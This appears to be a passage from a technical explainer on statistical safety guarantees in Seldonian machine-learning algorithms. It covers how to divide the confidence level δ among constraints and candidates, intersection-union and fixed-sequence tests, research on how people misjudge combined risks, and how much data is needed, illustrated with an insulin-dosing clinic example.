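The union bound also applies to the probabilities of failing each test, so the candidate passes all three with probability at least 0.80 under the equal division and 0.87 under the unequal one. Both divisions give the same joint guarantee of 0.05, but under the unequal one the limit on the probability of returning a model that makes low blood sugar more common falls from 0.0167 to 0.002.

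If the staff put the harm of violating the three constraints at 100, 30 and 20, the largest expected harm that the shares allow falls from 2.5 to 1.24. The division that would help this candidate most, about 0.004, 0.004 and 0.042, would lower the sum of the failure chances only from 0.128 to 0.120, so the clinic loses little by favouring the most dangerous constraint.

This works well because the most dangerous constraint is also easy to confirm. If the margins were reversed, with three standard errors for low blood sugar and five for the error gap, the same unequal shares would make a good candidate fail constraint 1 about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent with equal shares. A clinic that doesn't know which constraint will be hardest to confirm would do better with equal shares. The clinic can use the candidate data to estimate the margins, but it must fix the shares before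 it looks at the safety data. Otherwise it could give the largest share to whichever constraint was about to fail, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Unequal shares also move risk between people. In the example, most of the allowed risk is the risk that the model makes noticeably more errors for one sex, and patients of that sex might disagree that this violation is the least serious of the three.

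### Whether people see how risks add up

A user who enters several values of δ has to notice that they add up. In the psychology study *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a combination of events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance that several events all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one does. Both estimates stayed too close to the probabilities of the single events. Clinic staff who made the same errors would be overconfident, because they would overestimate the chance that all three constraints hold and underestimate the chance that at least one fails.

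Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which is impossible. Participants' answers looked more like averages of the two probabilities, and they had not misread "or" as "one but not both". This mistake would be especially tempting with δ, because the average of ten values of 0.05 is still 0.05, while their sum is 0.5.

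A more recent experiment resembles the situation of a user with a list of values. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) told participants that everyone had a 58 per cent chance of a flea bite that causes an infection. One group read that a single kind of flea was responsible. The other read the separate chances for seven kinds, which averaged about 8 per cent and added up to 58. Both groups then rated how likely people were to get the infection.

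The group with seven small numbers gave lower ratings on average. Most of its members still answered close to 58 per cent, but a minority gave much lower answers. The researchers asked participants to explain their ratings. Of the 192 included in the analysis, 84 per cent of those with one number mentioned the total, compared with 61 per cent of those with seven. Splitting the risk made no detectable difference to the ratings of people who mentioned the total, but it made a large difference among those who did not, some of whom had averaged the seven numbers instead of adding them.

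Ingendahl and colleagues caution that people explained their ratings after giving them, so some may have invented a reason for a low answer. The result still suggests that any screen listing separate values of δ should display the total prominently. Many participants who saw seven numbers did not mention the total even though it was in front of them, and someone who enters ten values of δ without ever seeing a total has a harder task.

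People misjudge risk in both directions. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports a quiz in which visitors guessed the risk of exposure at events of different sizes. The average guess was only 2.49 percentage points too low, but individual errors were large, with a slight majority guessing too low and many others too high. Warning every user that risks add up could make some too cautious, whereas showing them a calculated total would help both groups.

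In *Narrative visualizations*, Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) similarly summarise earlier research as showing that people underestimate accumulating risks on average, perhaps because some underestimate them severely while others overestimate them slightly. In their own study, held just before Thanksgiving in 2020, one group saw a series of pictures explaining how a 4 per cent infection rate leads to a 40 per cent risk at a dinner for ten. The 40 per cent is the sum of the ten individual risks, which is the most the combined risk could be. If the infections were independent, it would be about 34 per cent. An explanation of several values of δ could also add them up, as long as it presented the sum as an upper limit.

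More practice may not be enough to correct these errors. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), experience with the single events made people's estimates correlate more closely with the true probabilities, but people still overestimated the chance that all the events would happen. Memory aids showing the single probabilities reduced the overestimation, so a screen that keeps every δ visible might also help.

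*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* favours giving pilots the accumulated risk of meeting hazardous weather at least once on a route, instead of assuming that they can work it out in their heads. The case for showing the accumulated risk is even stronger with δ, because the software already has every number needed to calculate it.

### One delta for each constraint, or one total

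The Seldonian Toolkit interface takes a separate δ for each constraint, and Hoag and colleagues set no limit on the number of constraints. If a user set twenty constraints at δ = 0.05 each, the union bound on the probability that at least one guarantee fails would be 1, which gives no joint guarantee, although the interface would still show 5 per cent for each constraint. Each added constraint forbids another kind of harm, but it also adds another guarantee that could fail.

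Separate values let users say which violations matter most. A doctor can demand 0.002 for low blood sugar and accept 0.04 for the error gap, and each number refers to a harm the doctor understands.

People are more likely to ask about the chance of receiving a model that breaks any of their rules, and a single total limits that chance. The software can divide the total among the constraints, and the limit stays the same when someone adds another. Each share gets smaller, however, so No Solution Found becomes more likely, and a user might remove a useful constraint to avoid it. A single total also doesn't distinguish severe violations from minor ones. With a total of 0.05 and no stated shares, the doctor knows only that the chance of a model that makes low blood sugar more common is at most 0.05.

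Ono and colleagues use an arrangement between these two. In their example, a passenger in a small automated aircraft wants to fly over a scenic area and then land at a chosen town. The passenger accepts up to a 1 per cent chance of missing these goals, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner divides each allowed risk among the many moments of the flight. The passenger sets just two limits, for two very different harms, and never has to consider the hundreds of smaller constraints behind them.

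The clinic could similarly set a total of 0.01 for the two blood-sugar constraints and 0.04 for the error gap. The software could then display:

> Of 1,000 clinics like ours, on average at most 50 will receive a model that breaks one or more of our rules. At most 2 will receive one that makes low blood sugar more common, at most 8 one that makes high blood sugar more common, and at most 40 one whose error gap is too large.

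The total comes first because some readers may lose sight of it once they see the smaller numbers. None of the experiments on combined risks asked anyone to set a δ, so only a new experiment could show whether this display leads to better choices than three separate boxes. Participants could choose their values and then say how many of the 1,000 clinics might receive a model that breaks at least one rule. Anyone who entered 0.05 in all three boxes and answered "50" would have made the averaging mistake.

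## When delta has to be divided and when it does not

If the clinic sets all three values of δ to 0.05, the union bound limits the chance of receiving a model that breaks at least one rule to 0.15. No tighter bound follows from the three separate guarantees alone. But the clinic's algorithm fixes one candidate before it looks at the safety data, and returns that candidate only if it passes all three tests. The chance is therefore at most 0.05, and the clinic does not have to divide δ among the constraints.

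### One candidate that must pass every test

Suppose the candidate data have already produced the candidate θ, so that only the safety data are left to chance. If θ meets every constraint, returning it cannot be a violation. If θ violates some constraint i, the algorithm can return it only if it passes every test, including test i:

Pr(the algorithm returns θ) = Pr(U₁ ≤ 0 and … and Uₙ ≤ 0) ≤ Pr(Uᵢ ≤ 0) ≤ δᵢ.

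The last step is the earlier proof for a single constraint. The same reasoning applies to whatever candidate the first part of the data produces, and no δᵢ exceeds the largest one, so

Pr(the algorithm returns a model that violates at least one constraint) ≤ max(δ₁, …, δₙ).

The union bound is higher because it counts the full δ for every constraint. The failure rates cannot add up that way here, because each run has only one candidate. A candidate that violates constraint 1 passes at most 5 per cent of the time, so constraint 1 could fail in 5 per cent of runs only if every run produced such a candidate. If half the runs produce a candidate that violates only constraint 1, and the other half produce one that violates only constraint 2, each constraint can fail in at most 2.5 per cent of runs.

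The same holds for the line-fitting problem, which has two limits on the error, each with δ = 0.1. Because the algorithm tests both limits on one fixed candidate, the true upper bound is 10 per cent of runs instead of 20.

The proof does not assume that the tests are independent, which matters because the clinic runs all three on the same 1,600 patients. A candidate that violates two constraints is accepted only if it passes both of those tests. If the tests were independent, each at 0.05, this would happen at most 0.25 per cent of the time. But tests on the same records may give wrong results together, so the upper bound is still 5 per cent.

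The clinic gains most on the constraint that is hardest to confirm. The good candidate in the discussion of unequal shares had margins of five standard errors on constraints 1 and 2 and three on constraint 3:

| δ for constraints 1, 2 and 3 | Ceiling on any violation | Sum of the good candidate's chances of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0167, 0.0167, 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.196 |
| 0.002, 0.008, 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.128 |
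| 0.002, 0.008, 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.109 |
| 0.050, 0.050, 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.088 |

A clinic that divides 0.05 equally therefore gets a joint guarantee three times as strict as the one it wanted, and more than doubles this candidate's chance of failing. Unequal values still make sense when some violations are worse than others. In the third row, for example, the limit for low blood sugar stays at 0.002 while constraint 3 gets the full 0.05.

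The chance of wrongly refusing a good candidate still grows with the number of tests. With ten independent tests and a margin of three standard errors on each, a good candidate passes them all about 40 per cent of the time when each test uses δ = 0.05, but less than 2 per cent of the time when the user divides 0.05 into ten shares of 0.005.

### Intersection-union tests

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The hypothesis to reject is that at least one of the three constraints is violated (a union), and rejecting it requires passing all three tests (an intersection). Roger Berger described such tests in 1982 for acceptance sampling, where a buyer accepts a batch of goods only if it meets several standards.

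Medical regulators apply the same rule to clinical trials. Some Alzheimer's drug trials, for example, have had to show a benefit in both thinking and daily life. When a trial must succeed on both endpoints, researchers can test each at the full significance level. If success on either one would be enough, they have to divide the level or otherwise correct for having two chances of a false positive.

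P-values give another way to state the result. The p-value of a safety test is the smallest δ at which the candidate would pass it. Suppose the clinic's candidate has p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03. It passes all three tests at δ = 0.05 because the largest, 0.03, is below 0.05. If the clinic had divided δ into three shares of 0.0167, the candidate would have failed the third test and the algorithm would have returned No Solution Found.

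*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) proves that this largest p-value is itself a valid p-value for the hypothesis that at least one risk is too high. If risk i is too high, its p-value is u or less with probability at most u. The largest p-value is never smaller than the p-value for risk i, so the same bound applies to it. The result also appears in the paper's starting point, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which gives a method for adjusting the settings of a finished model. Both methods guarantee that all the limits hold together with probability 1 − δ.

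In one experiment, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues let a language model skip parts of its computation. The model had to judge how one sentence relates to another, with three possible answers. They limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss on the worst of the three answers, using a single δ of 0.1. The limit on the worst answer amounts to three constraints, one for each answer, but using the largest p-value covers them all without reducing δ. When the limit on the average was strict, it determined which settings passed, and the loss on the worst answer stayed well below its limit. As they relaxed the limit on the average, the limit on the worst answer began to determine which settings passed.

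One weak result blocks a claim under this rule. In *Familial inference*, Thompson, Forbes and colleagues (2023) use a test of the same form for a different problem, that a finding can depend on whether the researcher tests the mean or the median. They use data on 83 species to test whether mammals spend as much time asleep as awake. The p-value is 0.698 for the mean and 0.028 for the median. Claiming a difference on both measures requires using the larger value, so the claim fails at the 0.05 level. Their own method, which covers a whole family of averages between the median and the mean, also finds too little evidence of a difference. They accept that such a strict test could miss a useful treatment, because it also makes researchers less likely to promote a useless or harmful one.

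### Algorithms with a different design

The definition of a Seldonian algorithm does not require the algorithm to test a single candidate or to make that candidate pass every test. An algorithm that does neither could violate each of the three constraints in a different 5 per cent of runs, and so violate at least one constraint in the full 15 per cent of runs.

Suppose the clinic learns separate dosing models for breakfast, lunch and dinner, tests each one at 0.05, and adopts whichever ones pass. An unsafe breakfast model can then be adopted even if the dinner model fails its test. If all three models are unsafe, the chance of adopting at least one could be as high as 15 per cent. If the clinic instead adopts the models only when all three pass, the chance of adopting an unsafe model is at most 5 per cent.

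A buyer of such software therefore needs to know how the algorithm tests candidates, as well as the δ for each constraint. If the supplier confirms that the algorithm tests one fixed candidate and returns it only if it passes every test, the buyer can use the largest δ as the overall bound. Otherwise, the buyer has to add the δ values.

### Several bounds inside one constraint

In their 2019 regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues limit the absolute difference between two groups' average prediction errors to a tolerance ε. They replace the absolute value with two conditions, that the difference is at most ε and that it is at least −ε. Because both must hold together with probability 1 − δ, they give each one δ/2.

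This division is valid but unnecessary. A difference that is too large breaks only one of the two conditions, and the candidate must still pass the test for that condition, so the algorithm could test each side at the full δ and keep the same guarantee. Regulators already accept this approach for generic medicines. A manufacturer shows at the 5 per cent level that the body absorbs a generic drug neither much more nor much less than the original by using a 90 per cent confidence interval, which leaves 5 per cent on each side. For an algorithm with plenty of data and δ = 0.05, testing each side at the full δ would shrink the t allowance by about 16 per cent.

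Division does become necessary when the software calculates one bound from several others. For the clinic's constraint 3, suppose the software puts an interval around each error rate, from L to U. To rule out too high a rate for men, it checks that

U(men) − L(women) ≤ 0.05.

If the true difference is above 0.05, a candidate can pass this check only if U(men) is below the true rate for men or L(women) is above the true rate for women. Either error alone may be enough, so their probabilities have to be added, and the software has to divide δ₃ between the two limits.

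The other two limits, L(men) and U(women), matter only if women have the higher error rate. A candidate cannot break the rule in both directions, so each of the four limits can have δ₃/2. By default, the Seldonian Toolkit divides a constraint's δ equally among the distinct quantities it has to estimate, then splits each quantity's share between its upper and lower limits. For constraint 3, this gives each limit δ₃/4, which is stricter than the guarantee requires.

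The difference can decide whether any model passes. Suppose the safety data contain 800 men and 800 women, the error rates are about 12 per cent, and δ₃ is 0.05. With t bounds, the results are:

| Method | δ for each bound | Allowance for chance | Largest observed gap that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, δ₃ divided by four | 0.0125 | 0.052 | None |
| Intervals, δ₃ divided by two | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
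| Direct estimate of the gap | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.023 |

With δ₃ divided by four, a candidate would fail even if men and women had identical error rates in the safety data. The direct estimate does best because it avoids combining intervals. Thomas and colleagues use one in their regression algorithm, pairing each record from one group with a record from the other and averaging the differences. The sampling errors in the two groups partly cancel in that average, whereas the interval method allows for both being unfavourable at once. If one group is larger, however, pairing leaves its surplus records unused.

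Some constraints cannot be estimated from sample averages without bias. Thomas and colleagues give the example of the 80 per cent rule from American employment law, which requires the rate of positive decisions for one group to be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the other. They therefore put an interval around each group's rate and combine the two. If one rate lies between 0.46 and 0.50 and the other between 0.50 and 0.54, the ratio is at least 0.46/0.54, or about 0.85, and the candidate passes. This result holds with confidence 1 − δ only if the algorithm has divided δ between the interval limits.

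Software that has to use intervals can still avoid wasting δ:

- Constants need no share. The 0.05 in constraint 3 and the 0.8 in the 80 per cent rule are exact numbers, so no sample can mislead anyone about them.
- A rate that appears twice in a formula needs only one interval, and so only one share.
- Some formulas need a limit in only one direction. To confirm that a false-negative rate is at most 0.1 per cent, the software needs only an upper limit, which can have the whole δ.
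- A rate that the data measure less precisely can have a larger share. This helps very little. If one group has seven times as many records as the other, the best division shrinks the total allowance by less than 3 per cent compared with an equal one.

The toolkit's default already follows the first two of these. The software must fix any division of delta before it accesses the safety data, as it must with the shares between constraints.

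### Several candidates tested on the same data

Requiring each candidate to pass more tests makes an unsafe model less likely to be accepted, but testing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one unsafe model is accepted. With five unsafe candidates at δ = 0.05, that probability could be as high as 25 per cent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of k candidates at δ/k. By the union bound, the chance that any unsafe candidate passes is then at most δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, because all the candidates that pass are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, the user can choose freely among them, even by comparing their performance on the same data.

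The number of constraints still does not affect how delta is divided. With five candidates and three constraints there are fifteen tests, but each needs a level of only 0.05/5 = 0.01 rather than 0.05/15. An unsafe candidate is accepted only if it passes all three of its tests, which happens with probability at most 0.01, so the correction has to cover only the five candidates.

Bonferroni works well for a short list like the one in the 2019 insulin experiment, but some searches cover thousands of candidates. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried 6,250 combinations of three settings for a system that finds and labels objects in photographs. Dividing δ = 0.1 equally among them gives each combination 0.000016. With a t bound and plenty of data, the allowance for chance would be more than three times as large as for a single candidate.

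Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The designer orders the candidates without looking at the safety data, and the algorithm tests them one at a time, each at the full δ. It stops at the first failure, and the user can choose any candidate that passed.

The proof depends only on the first unsafe candidate in the order. If that candidate fails its test, testing stops and no later candidate can pass. So an unsafe candidate can pass only if the first one does, which happens with probability at most δ, no matter how many unsafe candidates come after it.

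Suppose the clinic orders five dosing models from the smallest change in treatment to the largest, and calculates the largest p-value across the three constraints for each:

| Candidate | Largest p-value | Bonferroni, at 0.01 | Fixed sequence, at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 0.012 | Fails | Passes |
| 3 | 0.021 | Fails | Passes |
| 4 | 0.080 | Fails | Fails, and testing stops |
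| 5 | 0.030 | Fails | Not tested |

Fixed-sequence testing gives the clinic three models to choose from, compared with one under Bonferroni. It also rules out candidate 5, although its p-value is below 0.05. The clinic cannot skip candidate 4 after seeing it fail, because the proof depends on stopping at the first failure. If candidate 4 had come first, the procedure would have returned No Solution Found. Any order gives a valid guarantee, but a poor order can rule out good candidates.

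When the best place to start is unclear, fixed-sequence testing can begin at several points in the order and divide δ among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest about 20 starting points as an example, so each sequence would run at δ/20 however many candidates there are. They also compared fixed-sequence testing with Bonferroni at δ = 0.1, in a simulation with 1,000 settings where the risk was lowest in the middle of the range. With a risk limit of 0.15, only fixed-sequence testing found acceptable settings. With a limit of 0.2, the two methods did equally well.

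They also describe a more general method that gives each candidate a starting share of δ. When a candidate passes, its share goes to others. They used the method on an image classifier that had to meet two limits, one on how often it rejected ordinary images and one on how often it left out the right label. Over 1,000 random splits of the data with δ = 0.1, one version of the method broke the limits 10 per cent of the time, the most that δ allows. Bonferroni's actual failure rate is typically much lower than δ.

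The designer can also learn the order from data, as long as the tests use different data. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues split their data in two, as a Seldonian algorithm does. They use the first part to discard every setting that another setting beats on all the measures they care about, and then sort the rest by their estimated largest p-values. They run the fixed sequence on the second part.

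The benefit depends on the task. With an allowed accuracy loss of 2.5 percentage points, the method cut the computation needed to classify film reviews by a factor of 4.82, compared with 1.69 for the earlier way of learning the order. On a task that matched questions with answers, the factors were 1.37 and 1.35. Methods that did not correct for the number of candidate settings saved more computation, but they exceeded the limit on accuracy loss more often than δ allowed.

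The usual Seldonian algorithm is a fixed sequence with only one candidate. It could offer the user more choice without dividing δ by adding more ambitious candidates after the first and testing them only if the first passes. Adding a fallback candidate, to test only if the first fails, would require dividing δ. Running the whole algorithm again on another day raises a similar problem.

### Claims published one at a time

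Suppose the clinic publishes a list of the rules a model has passed, even when the model fails others. It might report that the new model "meets the rule on low blood sugar" although it failed the test for constraint 3. Each entry then depends only on its own test, so if each rule is tested at 0.05, an unsafe model has a separate chance of a false entry for every rule it breaks. With three rules, the chance of at least one false entry could again reach 15 per cent.

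To keep the whole list at 5 per cent, the clinic can divide δ among the rules. It can also apply fixed-sequence testing to the rules themselves: it orders them in advance, tests each at 0.05 and publishes nothing after the first failure. If low blood sugar, the most dangerous harm, comes first, the clinic can report on it at the full level whatever happens to the others.

Publishing the bounds themselves also requires dividing delta, even if the model has passed every test. In the earlier example with 1,600 records, the t bound on g₁ was −0.027, so the clinic could report at least 2.7 fewer lows per 100 days. That is a stronger claim than the rule requires. If the true reduction is 1 low per 100 days, the model meets constraint 1 but the published figure is wrong. Each bound computed at 0.05 has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so three published together have up to a 15 per cent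 chance of including at least one error. If the model passes every test, the clinic can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model meets all the rules, but not that all three figures are correct.

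## What a stricter level costs in data and in solutions found

A clinic that lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.001, or divides 0.05 among several tests, needs stronger evidence from its safety data. It can get this by collecting more records or by choosing a more cautious candidate with a larger margin. Otherwise, more of its runs will end in No Solution Found.

### Records needed for one test

Hoeffding's bound gives the simplest estimate. Let n now stand for the number of records in the safety test, and let m be the observed margin, which is how far the sample average lies below zero. If the measurements have a range of 1, the candidate passes when

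−m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ 0.

Moving m to the other side, squaring and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2m²).

| Observed margin | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 265 | 346 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 1,060 | 1,382 |
| 0.025 | 2,397 | 4,239 | 5,527 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 26,492 | 34,539 |

The middle level, 0.005, is each test's share when a user divides 0.05 equally among ten tests. At a margin of 0.05, that division raises the requirement from 600 records to 1,060. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001, a fiftyfold reduction, requires only 2.3 times as many records. Halving the margin requires four times as many, the same increase as lowering δ from 0.05 to about 6 in a million.

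In this formula, the margin affects the number of records needed more than δ does, because n grows with the square of 1/m but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The user has some control over the margin, since the tolerance is part of g. Suppose the clinic limits low blood sugar to 10 per cent of days, and the candidate would cause it on 7.5 per cent of days in the safety data, so the margin is 0.025. At δ = 0.05, the clinic needs 2,397 records. With a limit of 12.5 per cent, it would need 600.

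The number of records required grows with the square of the range of possible measurements. The clinic's measurements for constraint 1 run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so the clinic needs four times as many records as the table shows. The candidate that looked safer by four percentage points would have needed 3,745 records to pass under Hoeffding's bound, but the clinic had 1,600. About 170 would have been enough under the t bound.

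All these figures take the observed margin as given, but a clinic planning its data collection has to think about the true one. A candidate whose true margin is 0.05 will show an observed margin of at least 0.05 only about half the time. With 600 records, it would therefore fail about half the time. To keep the chance of refusing it below β, the clinic can apply Hoeffding's inequality a second time, to the risk of an unluckily high sample average. If M is the true margin, it needs

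n ≥ ( √ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β) )² / (2M²).

For a 90 per cent chance of passing at M = 0.05, this gives 2,111 records at δ = 0.05 and 3,438 at δ = 0.001. The stricter level requires 63 per cent more data, a smaller proportional increase than before, because much of the data is needed at either level to keep the good candidate from failing by chance.

### Showing that failures are rare

Hoeffding's bound is wasteful when the limit is close to zero. Take the hospital that wants its network to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 malignant tumours. If the true miss rate were p, the network would classify n malignant tumours without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can accept the network after n clean trials if that probability is at most δ, which requires

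n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.001, this zero-failure rule requires 2,995 clean trials at δ = 0.05 and 6,905 at δ = 0.001. Under Hoeffding's bound, the hospital would need about 1.5 million trials at δ = 0.05, because the observed margin is only 0.001 even with no failures. The t bound would pass the network too easily, after a handful of clean trials, because their standard deviation is zero. The zero-failure rule avoids the t bound's approximation but still requires independent trials from the right population.

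The limit p also affects the number of trials required more than the confidence level does. At δ = 0.05, lowering p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the requirement tenfold, to 29,956 trials.

The rule also often fails networks that are safer than required. A network that truly misses 1 tumour in 2,000, half the permitted rate, gets through 2,995 trials without a miss only 22 per cent of the time, and through 6,905 only 3 per cent of the time. Even a network with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail the longer test half the time. The hospital could decide beforehand to allow one miss, but it would need about 4,740 trials at δ = 0.05.

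### Why good candidates fail

The chance that a safe candidate passes is the power in the expected-cost calculation for choosing δ. Suppose a candidate for the clinic truly prevents 2 lows per 100 days, and the t bound and the standard deviation of 0.314 apply as before. Its chance of passing constraint 1 is:

| Records in the safety test | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
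| 1,600 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3,200 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 6,400 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.98 |

A stricter level lowers the clinic's chance of adopting the improvement most in the middle of this range. With 6,400 records, choosing δ = 0.001 barely lowers that chance, but with 1,600 it makes a refusal likely where success had been likely. Doubling the improvement to 4 lows prevented per 100 days would help as much as quadrupling the records. With its 1,600 records, the clinic has a 90% chance of adopting an improvement only if it prevents at least 2.3 lows per 100 days at δ = 0.05, or 3.4 at δ = 0.001.

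Noise affects the amount of data needed in the same way as the margin. If the standard deviation doubles, the t bound needs four times as many records for the same power. Importance sampling often has high variance because a few heavily weighted days can dominate the average.

The split matters because only the safety data count towards n. If the clinic divided its 2,000 records equally, the test would have 1,000 records, and the chance of passing at δ = 0.05 would fall from 0.82 to 0.64. The extra candidate data might lead to a better candidate, but its margin would have to be about 26 per cent larger to make up for the smaller test.

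More constraints also lower the chance of success. If a good candidate passes each of ten independent tests 90 per cent of the time, it passes all ten only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Without independence, that chance could be as high as 90 per cent if the tests always failed together, or zero if no two ever did. For a 90 per cent chance of passing all ten independent tests, the candidate has to pass each one about 99 per cent of the time. At δ = 0.05, that takes about 1.8 times as many records as a single test with a 90 per cent pass rate. Also dividing δ by ten would raise this to about 2.8 times as many, but a clinic whose single candidate must pass every test doesn't need to divide it.

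An algorithm that always answers No Solution Found satisfies any δ, even zero, but is useless. A less obvious version of the same trick could fool a buyer. Suppose an algorithm is valid at δ = 0.05 and returns a model in 80 per cent of runs. If its designer makes it discard the result at random in 98 runs out of 100, the chance of returning a violating model falls to at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the algorithm meets a level fifty times as strict. But it now returns a model in only 1.6 per cent of runs, and those models are just as likely to be unsafe as before. A clinic comparing suppliers should therefore ask how often each algorithm returns a model, as well as what δ it meets.

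### How much data the algorithms needed

Experiments on Seldonian algorithms usually report both rates. Two recent studies outside that tradition offer the same kind of guarantee. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, choose which users of a technology company's service should get text messages. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, train controllers for simulated robots. None of the experiments in the table varies δ.

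| Source and task | δ | What varied | Models returned | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues: invented job applicants | 0.05 | Records, from 100 to 1,000,000 | In most runs from about 10,000 records (t bound) or 300,000 (Hoeffding) | Below 5 per cent (t bound), none (Hoeffding) |
| Thomas and colleagues: students' grades, five fairness rules | 0.05 | Number of records | Consistently, given enough data | Below 5 per cent |
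| Thomas and colleagues: simulated insulin treatment | 0.05 | Days of data | In some runs at one month, in all at about five | None |
| Hoag and colleagues: invented house prices | Not stated | Number of records | Only from about 1,000 records | None |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*: language models | 0.1 | Nothing (1,000 training points) | In all 30 runs | None |
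| Cho and colleagues: text messages | 0.1 | Number of records | In 99 per cent of runs at 12,000 records | None |
| Curcio and colleagues: simulated robots | 0.01 | Task and noise | One for every task, with no rate given | None in the final check |

These results show how solutions become more common as data accumulate at a fixed confidence level. The effect of a stricter δ on data requirements and solutions found has to be worked out from the formulas.

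The job-applicant experiment shows the effect of the choice of bound alone. Thomas and colleagues ran each algorithm 200 times at each data size. The version that used Hoeffding's bound needed about thirty times as many records as the t version to return a model in more than half of its runs. Scores ran from −3 to 3, so the possible errors spanned several points, and Hoeffding's bound had to allow for that full range. For a given margin, even raising δ to 0.5 would have cut the number of records it needed by a factor of less than five. A user who needs a small δ and has little data gains far more from a tighter bound, but the guarantee is then approximate.

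The grade study used records from 43,303 students in Brazil. The algorithms had to predict from nine entrance exam scores whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0. For each of the five fairness definitions, the researchers drew 250 training sets at every size and tested the models on a larger sample of the remaining students. They acknowledge that enforcing fairness sometimes led to low accuracy and few solutions. With enough data, their algorithms consistently returned fair models about as accurate as the best alternatives. The researchers expect that tighter bounds and better candidate selection would reduce the data needed.

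In a second experiment on the same students, the researchers used the algorithm to predict the grade average itself, with a tolerance of 0.05 and the t bound. They trained it 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and it returned a model every time. Because any two of those training sets were identical except for one student, the runs show that this one large data set was big enough, but they are weak evidence of how often another university would get a model.

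The insulin simulation needed few records. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials, and initially simulated one adult who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. Each day the calculator used a new pair of values for CR and CF from a range that a physician might propose. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original. Only about a quarter of the days had values within any one candidate range, so 75 days of data supplied about 19 usable days for each. The algorithm also divided δ by 28 to cover the 27 candidates and the current treatment. With 19 days, this division raises the t allowance from 1.7 to 3.3 standard errors.

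Even so, the algorithm with the safety test began returning new treatments frequently at about 75 days, roughly when an otherwise similar algorithm without the test began to make safe choices 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee therefore added little waiting. The task made this easier because the physician's range included both settings that caused frequent lows and settings close to the best available, which left room for a large margin. The researchers also reduced the noise with an approximate model of the patient. A clinic whose treatment is already good would have smaller improvements to find and would wait longer.

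Hoag and colleagues used the toolkit to predict house prices from size, requiring similar accuracy in two postal areas. The algorithm returned no model until it had about 1,000 records. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model, and its models were more accurate, but they never met the requirement.

Hoag and colleagues also mention Seldonian algorithms for contextual bandits and for populations that change, and both settings require more data for a given δ. In a contextual bandit problem, a system chooses one action for each case and records only that action's outcome. If the old system chose the same action as the new system would in only one case out of ten, importance weights multiply those results by ten. The range of the measurements grows tenfold, so Hoeffding's bound needs a hundred times as many records. The t bound needs roughly ten times as many if the outcome is rare.

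If the patient population may change, a candidate has to pass the safety test at the worst mix of patients the user wants to cover. Suppose a candidate for the clinic prevents 4 lows per 100 days among adults but only 1 among teenagers, who make up a fifth of the 1,600 safety records. At δ = 0.05, it passes more than 99 per cent of the time with the present mix. If the clinic wants the guarantee to hold even when half its patients are teenagers, the chance of passing falls to 82 per cent, because the average benefit shrinks and the 320 records from teenagers carry more weight. At δ = 0.001, the same change lowers the chance from 89 to 29 per cent.

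### How strongly the trials support the guarantee

By the zero-failure rule, if 200 independent trials at one data size contain no violations, as in the insulin study, the true failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That comfortably supports a δ of 0.05, but checking a δ of 0.001 in the same way would take 2,995 trials with no violations.

There is less evidence from language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* reports 30 trials at δ = 0.1, each using the smallest of its three models and a training set resampled from the same data. No trial returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 trials without a failure would still occur about 4 per cent of the time, so the result only just supports the stated level. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials never showed the test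 stopping an unsafe model.

The high pass rate probably reflects how HC-RLHF trains its candidates. During training, the average cost of the model's responses must stay below the threshold by a margin equal to four times the t allowance for one training batch plus twice the allowance for the safety test. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 would make both allowances at least 2.4 times as large. A user might then receive a more cautious, less helpful model instead of seeing No Solution Found more often. An experiment that reported only the rate of No Solution Found would not detect this loss of helpfulness.

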